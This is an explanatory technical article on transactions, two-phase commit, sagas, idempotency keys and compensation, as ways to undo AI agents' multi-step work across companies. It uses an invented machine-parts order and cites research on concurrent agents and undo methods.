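# Compensating transactions and sagas as a way to undo the work of AI agents across organisations

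## Why can one transaction not simply span several companies?

A compensating transaction is a new action that makes up for an earlier one that has already taken effect, such as a refund. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) gives the example of an employer who has underpaid someone and makes a further transaction to pay the missing sum. A saga is a long task split into steps that take effect one at a time, with compensating transactions to run if the task cannot finish. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed sagas for database jobs that ran so long that they delayed other users' jobs.

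The method is relevant to AI agents because they also do long tasks in steps. An agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It acts through tool calls, each of which is a single request to outside software, such as booking, paying or sending a message. If the task involves another organisation, the counterparty is that organisation or the agent acting for it. If an agent completes four tool calls at three companies and fails on the fifth, the job is left half-finished and somebody has to clear it up.

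An older and tidier alternative to compensation is to make the whole job one all-or-nothing transaction, so that nobody ever sees a half-finished state. This works very well inside a single bank but mostly does not work between companies.

### An order for machine parts

Take an invented order. A manufacturer's agent has five things to do:

1. reserve €20,000 in the manufacturer's own budget for the parts;
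2. book a carrier for €1,200, on terms that include a €200 cancellation fee;
3. send a confidential drawing of the part to the supplier's agent;
4. have the supplier cut €8,000 worth of metal to that drawing;
5. pay the supplier €20,000.

The manufacturer contracts with the carrier and the supplier, and a bank moves the money, so the records that change are in the systems of four organisations. The manufacturer wants a guarantee that either all five steps happen or none do.

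### What a transaction guarantees

A transaction is a group of changes that a system applies completely or not at all. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate and then become bound all at once by a signature or handshake. Wary parties appoint an escrow officer to coordinate this step. Two years later, Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, introduced the acronym ACID for four guarantees: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. Their standard example is a money transfer, in which a program subtracts an amount from one account, adds it to another, writes a line in a history file and commits, which makes the changes final.

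Atomicity means that the debit and the credit both happen or neither does, and that the user can tell which. Consistency means that a transaction which reaches its end leaves only legal results in the database, so a transfer cannot create money. Isolation hides the intermediate state from everyone else. Without it, another program could act on the reduced balance before the transfer failed and the old balance was restored. Durability means that a committed transaction's results survive any later malfunction. Haerder and Reuter point out that the system has no control over a transaction after the commit, so if its data were wrong, only a countertransaction can remove the effects.

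Databases commonly use locks to isolate transactions. A lock reserves a record for one transaction, and any other transaction that needs to change the record waits until the lock is released. The wait is tolerable as long as transactions are short. Haerder and Reuter assumed that each takes between 10 milliseconds and one second, and they conceded that the steps of a computer-aided design project, which take days or weeks, are too long to treat as indivisible. The parts order is much closer in length to the design project than to the money transfer.

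Part of the order also happens outside any database. Gray described a class of "real" actions that nobody can undo once they have happened, and his examples include cash dispensers and airplane wings. Cutting metal is also a real action, so a transaction can cover the supplier's record of the job but not the cutting itself.

### Two-phase commit, message by message

Suppose the four organisations still want to commit the records of the order together. The manufacturer's system cannot simply send "commit" to everybody, because one of the others may refuse after the rest have complied. Two-phase commit avoids this by first asking every participant whether it can commit. *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of the database textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), describes it as the simplest and most popular protocol for this purpose. Here the coordinator is a process at the manufacturer,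 and the participants are the manufacturer's finance system, the carrier, the supplier and the bank.

1. The coordinator sends a vote request to every participant.
2. A participant that is able to carry out its part writes a "yes" record in its own log, so that the promise survives a crash, and then sends YES. A participant that is unable or unwilling sends NO and drops the transaction at once.
3. The coordinator collects the votes. If all of them are YES, it writes a commit record in its log and then sends COMMIT to everyone. If there is a single NO, or if a vote fails to arrive in time, it sends ABORT to those that voted YES.
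4. Each participant that voted YES waits for the decision, carries it out and releases its locks.

The waiting in step 4 is a bigger problem than the message traffic, which is slight. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) count 3N − 1 messages for N participants when one participant starts the process by voting yes without being asked. That makes eleven messages for the four participants here.

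A participant can back out at any time before it votes YES. After that, it can neither cancel nor commit on its own. If the manufacturer's coordinator goes down after the supplier has voted YES, the supplier cannot cancel, because the coordinator may already have sent COMMIT to the carrier. It cannot commit either, because the bank may have voted NO. The stock and machine hours it reserved for the order therefore stay locked until the coordinator returns, however long that takes. Restarting the supplier's computer does not release them, because on recovery the database finds the YES vote in its log and takes the same locks again.

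The supplier can ask the other participants for the decision. If the carrier has received it, the carrier can pass it on. If the bank has not voted yet, it can still abort, which aborts the transaction for everyone. But if every participant the supplier can reach has voted YES and none has received the decision, they all wait.

Better engineering makes blocking rarer but does not rule it out. Bernstein and colleagues state that any protocol of this kind can leave participants blocked if communication can fail. To avoid this, a participant would have to vote and learn everyone else's vote in the same instant. Three-phase commit, a variant that adds a round of messages, avoids blocking when machines crash, as long as they do not all crash together and there is a known upper limit on how long a message can take. Murat Demirbas (2025), in *Chapter 7*, a commentary on the textbook, objects that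 such limits are unrealistic even inside today's data centres. They are unlikely to be more realistic for traffic between four companies over the public internet.

There is a cost in availability as well, even when nothing gets stuck. A transaction that involves ten systems can commit only while all ten are up. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the share of time when all of them are up is

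0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990,

or about 99.0%. Each system by itself is down for roughly 9 hours a year, whereas the group is unable to commit for about 87. With a hundred such systems the joint figure falls to about 90%.

### What a company boundary adds

The same problems arise inside one company, but there the people whose stock is locked and the people whose coordinator crashed have the same employer. An administrator with access to both logs can look up the outcome or, at worst, impose one. Nobody has that access and authority across both the manufacturer and the supplier. The supplier's own administrator could force the transaction to abort locally, but this would break the promise the supplier made by voting YES, and the carrier may already have sent a truck to collect parts that will not be made.

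A lock is also a strange thing to grant to an outsider, because it has no price and no time limit. A customer with a slow system, or one that wants to keep rivals away from the supplier's machines, could collect the supplier's YES and then not answer, and the protocol would not let the supplier release the lock on its own. The textbook treatment does not cover such behaviour. Bernstein and colleagues assume that a site either works correctly or stops, and Gray and Lamport likewise assume that a failed process stops acting but never acts incorrectly. That is a fair assumption about one's own servers, but a much weaker one about a counterparty, who may vote YES without meaning it. The supplier could ask other participants for the outcome, but only if it knows who they are, and the list of participants would reveal which bank and which carrier the manufacturer uses.

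Efforts in the late 1990s to write standards for transactions across trust boundaries came to nothing. Pat Helland, then at Amazon, had long advocated distributed transactions, which span several machines, but his *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007) reported that developers of large applications did not use them. Projects that tried failed because the transactions hurt performance and were fragile. The updated version, published ten years later, illustrates the fragility with an airplane that needs all its engines to fly, so each extra engine makes it less available.

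Helland's argument is mostly about scale. Once an application's data is spread over thousands of machines, and moves between them as the application grows, a programmer cannot know whether two records share a machine. An atomic transaction must therefore stay within one "entity", a set of data with a single key and a single home, both within an application and between applications. Helland presents this as opinion and bases the starting assumptions on experience, without measurements. Four companies sharing one order also do not have a problem of scale. The more relevant point for the parts order is the updated article's passing remark that applications may need to span trust boundaries. The protocol itself gives reason to take that remark seriously, because its locks have no time limit and there is no one to settle a stuck vote.

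Helland replaces the lock with the tentative operation, a reservation that the requester may later confirm or cancel. For example, a warehouse sets stock aside for an order without knowing whether the order will go through. The uncertainty remains, but firms now handle it in their terms of business, as they always have, through deadlines and cancellation clauses. Step 2 of the parts order works this way. The carrier does not know whether the manufacturer will need the truck, but it has accepted that uncertainty on its own terms and gets €200 if the truck is not needed.

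### Where two-phase commit still runs

The industry still uses two-phase commit, for example in Google's database Spanner. Spanner keeps its data in groups of replicas, and the replicas in each group stay in agreement through Paxos, a protocol that lets a set of machines settle on a value as long as a majority of them are working. Most transactions touch only one group. When a transaction touches several, the leaders of those groups carry out two-phase commit, and because the coordinating group keeps its state on several machines, losing one does not freeze the rest. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *Spanner*, cite Helland among those who consider the overhead of two-phase commit too high. They reply that programmers should deal with slow transactions when they become a bottleneck, rather than always having to code around the lack of transactions. In his updated article, Helland concedes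 the point about Spanner, and about the fault-tolerant Tandem machines of the 1980s, but objects that most developers had no access to anything like them.

Gray and Lamport had worked out the general form of the repair earlier. Their Paxos Commit uses 2F + 1 coordinators and makes progress while at least F + 1 of them work, so with five coordinators, two can fail. Ordinary two-phase commit is the special case F = 0, with one coordinator whose failure can block progress. According to Demirbas, modern distributed databases often run two-phase commit over replicated groups in this way. *Marlin* (2025), a newer design for cloud databases, still uses two-phase commit for transactions with several participants. It avoids blocking by keeping all the logs in shared storage, so when one participant stops responding, a working machine can write the decision into that participant's log.

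That is a sensible fix inside one operator's cloud, but in the parts order it would mean the carrier's server writing entries in the supplier's order book, which no supplier will agree to. Extra coordinators are less intrusive, because the manufacturer could install them without asking anyone. They would protect the supplier if the manufacturer's system crashed, but not if the manufacturer chose to leave the outcome undecided. Spreading the coordinators over all four companies would stop the manufacturer from doing that, but Gray and Lamport's guarantees hold only if every company runs the protocol honestly.

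The five steps therefore commit separately, each in the system of the company that performs it. If the supplier's agent reports at step 4 that the metal is out of stock, the budget reservation, the carrier's booking and the delivery of the drawing have already taken effect at three companies, and there is no coordinator that could send those companies an ABORT.

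## How does a saga undo work that has already been committed?

A saga undoes committed work by running compensating transactions, which the designer writes in advance. These add new entries and leave the original ones in the records. For example, if an order fails after the carrier has committed a booking, the carrier's records will contain both the booking and its cancellation, whereas an aborted database transaction would have left them unchanged.

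### From one database to many

Garcia-Molina and Salem designed sagas for a single database. The steps of a long job commit one by one, so other users' transactions can run between them. The database management system guarantees that the saga either completes or compensates for the part that ran. They also analysed how to run sagas on a system that does not directly support them, which probably helped the idea spread.

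A blog post, *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, applies sagas to a trip service that makes bookings through several other services, each with its own database. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) calls sagas a practical solution for microservices, small programs that together make up a larger application.

When sagas were introduced in 1987, one system held all the data and could run the compensations itself. When the steps belong to several companies, the program in charge of the saga can only ask each company to run its own compensations.

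### Two permitted endings

Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ, and let Cᵢ be the compensation for step Tᵢ. A saga may end in one of two ways. Either every step runs:

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

or the first j steps run and the saga then works its way back through them:

T₁ T₂ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₂ C₁  (where 1 ≤ j < n)

A step that fails partway does not appear in the second line, because it is an ordinary transaction in its own system. That system rolls it back, which leaves nothing to compensate.

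In *ACTA*, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) proved that a saga that follows certain rules can have only these two histories. Under these rules, a compensation may begin only if its step has committed and the saga has aborted. Once the saga aborts, the compensations for all committed steps must also commit, in reverse order of the steps. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits.

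Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the manufacturer had insured the shipment under the carrier's booking number, it would want to cancel the insurance before the booking. Steps that ran in parallel have no such order, and in *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* (2010) their compensations also run in parallel.

In the same notation, a saga can be a step of a larger saga, an idea that goes back at least to *Modeling Long-Running Activities as Nested Sagas* (Garcia-Molina, Gawlick and colleagues, 1991). In the parts order, the supplier could treat its own share as a saga in which it sets metal aside, books a machine and then cuts the metal. If the machine was unavailable, the supplier would return the metal to stock itself, and the manufacturer would see only that one step had failed.

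A compensation reverses the effect of a step, which may differ from restoring the data to their earlier values. Suppose the manufacturer's budget stands at €100,000 and step 1 reserves €20,000, leaving €80,000. Another department then reserves €15,000, leaving €65,000. If the order fails, the compensation must add €20,000, bringing the balance to €85,000. Writing back the original €100,000 would wipe out the other department's reservation. A database can safely restore old values when it aborts an ordinary transaction because its locks have stopped other transactions from changing them, but a saga releases those locks when each step commits.

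The parties also agreed to some of the differences from the starting state, such as the carrier's €200 cancellation fee. Any difference that remains after compensation is called the residue.

### Going back or going forward

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. The alternative, forward recovery, means resuming the saga where it stopped and finishing it. This requires a save-point, which is a stored record of the saga's progress. If the saga makes a save-point before every step, a restarted program can repeat the interrupted step and continue. If it makes them less often, it compensates back to the latest save-point and then goes forward again.

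Whether a saga should retry a failed step or undo the earlier ones depends on why the step failed. If the manufacturer's server crashed, the order is still valid, and retrying preserves the work already done. If the supplier is out of metal, repeating the request will not help.

When a step fails, the program can sometimes try an alternative instead of undoing the earlier steps. *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) describes a traveller who plans to rent a car at the destination but is willing to take a limousine to the hotel. If the rental fails, the program switches to the limousine and keeps the plane ticket. The designer has to list such alternatives and their order of preference beforehand. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham add a simpler option, which lets the designer mark some steps as non-vital so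 that the saga continues if they fail.

They also describe a saga that can still be aborted after its last step. The last step then needs a compensation too, and the system has to keep the information that the compensations use, which it would normally discard once the saga committed. The manufacturer would have to keep booking numbers and receipts for as long as it might want to reverse the order.

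All this assumes that the compensations work. The formal model requires them to commit. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a compensation will succeed if the system keeps retrying it. *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs* allows for a compensation to fail, and treats the failure as a catastrophe that terminates the whole process.

In practice, a failed compensation can be repaired, even though the model treats it as a catastrophe. If the carrier's cancellation service is briefly down, retrying is enough. If the cancellation request contains a bug, every retry will fail, and a person has to correct the request or telephone the carrier before the remaining compensations can run. A saga tolerates this better than two-phase commit does because it holds no locks between steps, so a stuck compensation does not lock anyone else's records. The delay can still be expensive, since a carrier that charges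 €200 for a cancellation today may charge the full €1,200 once the truck has set off.

### Keeping track, and the lost reply

A saga needs a record of which steps have committed. Usually a coordinator, the program that sends the requests, keeps this record in a log on disk. It logs each request before sending it and each result after receiving the reply. If the coordinator crashes, it reads the log on restart and resumes carrying out the saga or undoing it, whichever it was doing before.

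*Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) describes a coordinator of this type. It receives a definition of the saga that pairs each step with its compensation. If any step fails, the coordinator sends compensations only to the steps that succeeded, because the failed ones changed nothing.

A saga can also work without a central coordinator. In *Accompanist* (2026), a system for programming several services together, one service reserves a product and another takes the payment. If a participant cannot commit its transaction, it rolls back its earlier ones and broadcasts the failure, and the others then roll back theirs. This means no company has to follow instructions from another company's coordinator. In the parts order, however, the carrier and the supplier would need a way to communicate, because the failure message has to reach everyone. With a coordinator at the manufacturer,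 they would not need to know about each other.

Both designs handle a reported failure well, but a missing reply is harder to handle. Suppose the coordinator asks the carrier for a truck and receives no answer within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the carrier may still be working on it, or the confirmation may have been lost after the carrier booked the truck. In all three cases, the log shows a request without a result. If the coordinator assumes the request failed and skips the compensation, the manufacturer may pay for a truck it does not want. If it sends the request again, two trucks may arrive.

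The remedy is to make the request idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the carrier performs it once or several times. Some requests, such as asking for a price, are naturally idempotent. To make a booking idempotent, the coordinator attaches an idempotency key, a unique label that it writes in its log before the first attempt and reuses on every retry. The carrier stores the key with the booking. If a second request arrives with the same key, the carrier returns the original confirmation instead of making a new booking. *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* explains that the recipient repeats its reply because it cannot know whether the sender received the first one.

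The coordinator can therefore retry until it gets an answer, which settles the ambiguous entry in the log. Even if the manufacturer has meanwhile decided to abandon the order, the coordinator repeats the booking request to find out what happened, then cancels any booking the reply confirms. If the first request never arrived, the retry creates a booking that the coordinator then has to cancel, at a cost of €200.

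A better interface would accept a cancellation by key, even for a booking that the carrier has not yet received. The carrier would store the cancelled key and reject the booking request if it arrived later. This can happen because messages do sometimes arrive out of order.

Compensations need their own keys, because otherwise a lost reply to a refund request could lead to two refunds. Keys also work only if the recipient honours them. If the carrier ignores a key or deletes it after an hour, a retry the next morning could create a duplicate booking. Even with a perfect log, the manufacturer's engineers may be unable to resolve an unanswered request to a company that offers neither keys nor a way to look up past bookings.

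### Which steps must come first?

Some steps cannot be compensated, and a saga can include one only in the right place. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, presented a model in which each part of a job is either compensatable or retriable. Zhang and colleagues, who credit Mehrotra's group with the general scheme, use three categories:

- A compensable step is one whose effects a further transaction can make up for after it has committed.
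- A retriable step is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts.
- A pivot step is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the traveller cannot return and which may also be sold out.

A transfer between two banks shows how the first two categories fit together. The withdrawal is compensable, since the bank can put the money back, but it is not retriable, because the account may not contain enough. The deposit is retriable, since accounts usually have no upper limit, but it is not compensable, because the recipient may spend the money before anyone tries to reverse it. The withdrawal should therefore come first. If it fails, there is nothing to undo, and if it succeeds, the deposit can be retried until it succeeds too. If the deposit came first, the recipient could be paid before the bank found that the sender had too little money, with no sure way to get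 the payment back.

The general rule follows from asking what happens at each point of failure. Once the pivot has committed, the saga cannot go back, so every later step must be certain to succeed, which makes it retriable. Before then the pivot may still fail, and the saga would have to return to the start, so every earlier step must be compensable. Two pivots are too many, because the second could fail after the first had committed, and the saga could then go neither back nor forward. The order is therefore:

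compensable steps → at most one pivot → retriable steps

A step that is both compensable and retriable can go on either side.

In the parts order, cutting the metal is the pivot, because the supplier may be unable to do it and it cannot be undone. Reserving the budget and booking the carrier are compensable, so they can come first. The payment belongs at the end. A payment can normally fail for lack of funds, but step 1 has set the money aside, so this one is retriable as long as there is cash behind the budget.

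Step 3, sending the drawing, does not fit the rule. It is retriable, because the manufacturer can resend the drawing until it arrives, but the manufacturer cannot make the supplier's staff forget what they have seen. A step that can be retried but not undone belongs after the pivot, yet the supplier needs the drawing in order to cut. Strictly speaking, then, no arrangement of the five steps obeys the rule. The manufacturer can run the order as a saga only if it accepts a weaker compensation for step 3, such as a request to delete the file.

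### Reserving instead of undoing

The manufacturer can avoid some of these difficulties by committing to less at the start. It can use tentative operations, which are cancellable reservations that replace locks between firms. These are the basis of a pattern called try-confirm/cancel. In the try phase, the coordinator asks each counterparty for a reservation. If all of them agree, it confirms each reservation, and if any refuses, it cancels the others.

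Cancelling a reservation is easier than compensating for a finished step, because the goods have not moved and the buyer has not paid. The supplier only has to put the metal back on sale. It may have turned away another customer in the meantime, though, so it may reasonably charge for the reservation or set a deadline on it.

The try phase resembles the voting round of two-phase commit, and a reservation resembles a YES vote. Unlike a YES vote, a reservation has a deadline, so the supplier can take its metal back if the manufacturer stops responding. But the deadline also means that one reservation can expire after another has been confirmed. For example, if the manufacturer confirms the truck at 11:58 and the supplier's reservation expires at noon, before the second confirmation arrives, the manufacturer has a truck and no parts. A confirmation can be retried only until the deadline, so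 the coordinator should not start confirming unless every reservation has enough time left. It should first confirm the reservation whose loss would do the most harm. If a confirmation still fails, the coordinator has to use ordinary compensation to undo whatever it has already confirmed.

*Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* builds larger agreements out of two-party reservations like these, and compares the result to buying a house. The buyer, the seller and the mortgage company each have an agreement with the escrow company, which alone controls whether the deal goes through. The manufacturer's coordinator has a similar role, but it is also the buyer.

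### The parts order, run twice

In the original order, the manufacturer's agent reserves the budget, books the carrier and sends the drawing. The supplier's agent then replies that the metal is out of stock. Step 4 has not committed, so it needs no compensation, and the coordinator works backwards from step 3:

1. It asks the supplier's agent to delete the drawing.
2. It cancels the truck, and the carrier charges €200.
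3. It releases the €20,000 in the budget.

The history is T₁ T₂ T₃ C₃ C₂ C₁, as the theory prescribes, so the saga has worked. The manufacturer has still lost €200 and shown a confidential drawing to a company that will not make the part.

The simplest way to save the €200 is to book the carrier after the supplier has cut the metal. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer then pays no fee. But the carrier's step now comes after the pivot, so it must be certain to succeed. This is nearly true for ordinary freight, because if one carrier is full another will take the load, perhaps for more than €1,200. If the parts need a special vehicle, the manufacturer could have €8,000 worth of cut metal and no way to move it.

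A tentative operation gives a better order. The agent reserves the budget, then asks the supplier to hold the metal and machine time for two days. Next it sends the drawing and waits for the supplier to accept the job. Only then does it book the carrier, tell the supplier to start cutting and, at the end, pay. The residue depends on the order of the steps and on the reason for the refusal:

| Order of steps | Supplier has no metal | Supplier cannot make the shape |
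|---|---|---|
| Budget, carrier, drawing, cutting, payment | €200 and a disclosed drawing | €200 and a disclosed drawing |
| Budget, drawing, cutting, carrier, payment | A disclosed drawing | A disclosed drawing |
| Budget, hold on metal, drawing, carrier, cutting, payment | Nothing | A disclosed drawing |

The rule about pivots does not settle the order of the compensable steps among themselves, but a small calculation does. Take two neighbouring steps, a and b, that fail independently with probabilities pₐ and p_b and cost cₐ and c_b to undo. If a goes first, the manufacturer pays cₐ for nothing whenever a succeeds and b then fails. The costs of failures elsewhere in the saga are the same either way. Step a should therefore go first if

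(1 − pₐ) · p_b · cₐ < (1 − p_b) · pₐ · c_b

Suppose the supplier has no metal for one order in ten and charges €50 to release a hold, while the carrier has no truck for one order in fifty and charges €200 to cancel a booking. Booking the carrier first costs an average of 0.98 × 0.10 × €200 = €19.60 in cancellation fees per attempted order. Placing the hold first costs 0.90 × 0.02 × €50 = €0.90. Steps that often fail and are cheap to undo should therefore come early, and steps with high cancellation fees should come late, when little else can go wrong.

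Even the best of these sequences leaves some money at risk. If the supplier's machine breaks down after the agent has booked the truck, the carrier still charges its €200. The manufacturer could ask the carrier for a free hold as well, if the carrier offers one, or book the truck later and risk a higher price.

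## How far must an undo reach once others have acted on the result?

A saga's compensations cover only its own steps, but each step becomes visible as soon as it commits, and other people and agents may act on it before the saga ends. A dependent action is one that someone took because of a step the saga later undoes. An undo has to deal with every dependent action that would have come out differently without that step. Finding those actions is often harder than reversing them, and their number can grow for as long as the error goes unnoticed.

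### What others see in the meantime

Suppose the supplier has 10 sheets of metal and puts 4 on hold for the parts order. Another customer's agent asks for 8 sheets, learns that only 6 are free and buys elsewhere. The parts order then fails, and the supplier releases the hold. The stock record correctly shows 10 free sheets again, but the supplier has lost the other sale. This problem is called a dirty read, because the second customer relied on a figure from a job that had not finished and later failed.

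A lost update occurs when one writer overwrites another's change without having seen it. For example, two of the supplier's sales agents read a stock of 10 sheets at the same moment. One sells 4 and records 6. The other sells 3 and records 7, which overwrites the first entry. The record now shows 7 sheets when only 3 are unsold. A compensation that writes back an old value, such as the original €100,000 budget, can likewise erase changes that others have made since.

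A saga gives up the isolation that would prevent both errors, and language-model agents leave more time between steps for something to go wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that the agents' inference takes seconds to minutes, while their tool calls finish in milliseconds. A record may therefore change several times after an agent reads it and before the agent acts.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a case in which a gap of a few seconds left an undo incomplete. It happened on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with shared software that starts and updates programs. A faulty update had put three services on a bad version, and agent A had to find and restore them while agent B prepared a trial copy of one of them. A listed the affected services before the copy existed. B read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created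 the copy at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds, but the copy stayed on the bad version.

Both agents reported success. Agent A saw the copy in its final check but judged it to be outside the assignment. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. No alarm went off because the copy was not yet receiving traffic.

### When is a compensation good enough?

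Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, set a standard for compensation that covers actions that depend on the original step. Colombo and Pace explain in their survey of the theory, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, that those actions should have the same outcome whether the step ran and was compensated or never ran.

Call the step T, its compensation C and the dependent actions D. The compensation is sound if

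T, then D, then C

ends in a state that D alone could have produced from the same start. The budget from the parts order gives one case where this holds and one where it does not. T reserves €20,000 out of €100,000, and C puts the €20,000 back.

| Dependent action D | Budget after T, D and C | Budget after D alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve €15,000 | 100,000 → 80,000 → 65,000 → €85,000 | €85,000 |
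| Move 10% of the remaining budget to a contingency fund | 100,000 → 80,000 → 72,000 → €92,000 | €90,000 |

In the first row, D and C commute: they give the same result in either order. The sequence T, D, C is therefore equivalent to T, C, D, in which C cancels T and only D is left. In the second row the order matters, because 10% of €80,000 is less than 10% of €100,000. The compensation has returned all the money T took, but the contingency fund is still €2,000 short. The undo must therefore reach D as well and move another €2,000 into the fund.

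Decisions cause more trouble than percentages. Suppose an order reduces a department's budget from €100,000 to €80,000, so the department does not buy a €90,000 machine. Compensating for the order restores the budget to €100,000, but without the order the department would have bought the machine and had €10,000 left. A search of the purchase log will not find this dependent action, because a purchase that never happened leaves no entry. Agents make many decisions of this kind, and few of them amount to adding or subtracting a fixed sum.

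The standard is also awkward to apply to a language model, which may choose differently on two runs from the same starting state. If the department's agent sometimes declines the machine even with €100,000 available, it could have declined when running alone, so the compensation counts as sound.

Requiring the compensated state to equal the original exactly is too strict for most businesses. Colombo and Pace describe a later approach in which the two states only have to be equivalent for a chosen purpose. The manufacturer could then disregard extra log entries and an agreed €200 fee, but still insist that no department exceed its budget. Colombo and Pace consider the assumptions behind the formal approaches, including that compensations never fail, quite rigid for practical use.

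### The domino effect

Dependent actions have dependent actions of their own. In 1975 Brian Randell described the domino effect, which can happen when programs that exchange messages each have their own way of going back to an earlier state. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) defines it as a single error that makes several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover.

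Two programs, A and B, both start at 9:00. A saves its state at 9:20 and 9:40, and B saves its state at 9:10 and 9:30. A sends B messages at 9:05, 9:25 and 9:45, and B sends A messages at 9:15 and 9:35. At 9:50, A detects an error that arose after 9:40, so it returns to its 9:40 state.

1. This withdraws A's message of 9:45, so B must return to 9:30, its last saved state before that message.
2. B's message of 9:35 is now void, and A must return to 9:20.
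3. That cancels A's message of 9:25, which sends B back to 9:10.
4. B's message of 9:15 goes too, and A is back at 9:00.
5. With A's first message gone, B also has to start again.

An error less than ten minutes old has cost both programs 50 minutes of work.

Randell's group proposed a remedy called the conversation. Programs that need to interact save their states together and exchange messages only with each other. When they finish, they check the result with an acceptance test. If the test fails, they all return to the common starting point and try another method, and nobody outside the conversation has received anything that needs withdrawing. Companies could not keep this up for long, because the supplier could not even order replacement metal from its own merchant until the parts order had passed its test.

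A saga avoids the domino effect by leaving other people's work in place. In an example from Colombo and Pace, one transfer pays €100 into account A and another moves €90 from A to B. Suppose A was empty before the first transfer, which turns out to be a mistake. Rolling everything back would mean taking the €90 from B, and then from anyone B has paid. A compensation can instead withdraw €100 from A, leaving it €90 overdrawn, and let B keep the money. Somebody then has to decide whether A may be overdrawn and who collects the debt. An exchange that cancels mistaken stock trades must similarly decide what to do about traders who have already resold the shares.

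Rewinding an agent does not avoid such choices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a rewound agent can conflict with its peers, which still hold the messages it sent before the rewind.

### Ways to limit the damage

A semantic lock is a mark on a record showing that an unfinished saga has changed it. The supplier could list the 4 sheets as "on hold until noon" instead of only lowering its stock to 6. The customer who wanted 8 sheets could then wait until noon or ask to be next in line. Unlike a database lock, the mark does not block access to the record, so it helps only if other programs check for it and respond sensibly.

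Version checks prevent lost updates. The second sales agent would send its change as "set the stock to 7 if the record is still at version 12". The first sale has already created version 13, so the system would reject the change, and the agent would read the new figure and try again. Commutative updates need no retry. If the agents send "subtract 4" and "subtract 3", the stock ends at 3 in either order.

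Lyu and colleagues object that most business logic does not commute. Even subtraction stops commuting when stock runs low. If there are 10 metal sheets in stock and two requests for 6 each, only the request processed first can succeed. Neither version checks nor commutative updates would have saved the sale of 8 sheets, because the stock record in that case was correct throughout.

They also measured how the classical protections perform when agents compete for the same data. On ten such workloads, agents without any coordination got the right result in only 13% of trials. With locks, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents were barely faster than when they ran one after another (1.04 times the speed). Checking for conflicts at the end, and restarting the whole task if there was one, was slower than running one after another (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens,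 the units in which language models process text.

Their own system, CoAgent, tells an agent when someone has changed data it has read. The agent judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. For writes that took effect in the wrong order, the system runs inverse actions that each tool registered in advance, much like a saga's compensations. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after another, at 1.4 times the speed. Even a cheap model misjudged a change's relevance in only 5% of trials. However, the system has to see every agent's tool calls, which is reasonable inside one company but hard to arrange between the manufacturer and the supplier. Even inside one company, agents often lack simpler safeguards. According to *S-Bus* (2026), the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI don't control which agent may write to shared data.

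Checks on writes also miss agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports 900 sessions with GPT-4o, an older model, split evenly over three workloads and three set-ups. In one set-up, snapshot isolation, each agent works from a consistent copy of the data and the system checks its writes for conflicts at the end. This check missed a stale read in 3 of 100 sessions on a ticket-sorting workload. One agent wrote a ticket twice, while another read the first version and passed its decision on. The second agent had written nothing, so the system had nothing to check. The same gap would exist with a newer model, and it matters between companies because their agents mostly influence each other by sending messages.

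If prevention fails, someone has to trace what depended on the error. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) does this for a single agent whose stored memories contain a mistake. The method builds a graph linking the faulty memory to every later step that may have used it, removes from the graph any steps that a trusted source independently supports, and reruns only the remaining steps that affect the answer. It repairs the agent's own records but cannot undo effects in the outside world.

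Tracing the decisions that relied on a bad record requires the agent to have logged, when it acted, which information it was using. Few systems log this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the vast majority of systems offer no bounded list of decisions to repair after a bad record is discovered.

### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested how well simple undo methods work after others have made later edits. Their first experiment used four small text files with different character sets and line endings. After an agent edited a file, either nobody edited it further, someone edited a separate paragraph, or someone edited the same line. They then tried to remove the agent's edit in three ways: restoring a saved copy of the whole file, restoring that copy only if the file had not changed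 since the agent's edit, and using a three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

| After the agent's edit | Restore saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
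| Later edit to the same line | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

The result in every cell held for all four files. A further scenario, in which the system withheld the edit because it could not save a copy first, brings the total to 48 observations. The four files are close variants of each other, so "four out of four" shows that the result is repeatable but does not estimate how often it would occur in an office.

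The second experiment covered Git, which stores versions of files as commits, and the database SQLite. It had 16 scenarios with two text variants each, and a full repeat gave the same results. In Git, undoing an ordinary commit worked both times. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the standard command for removing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's, although the contributor's file remained on disk. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge in progress.

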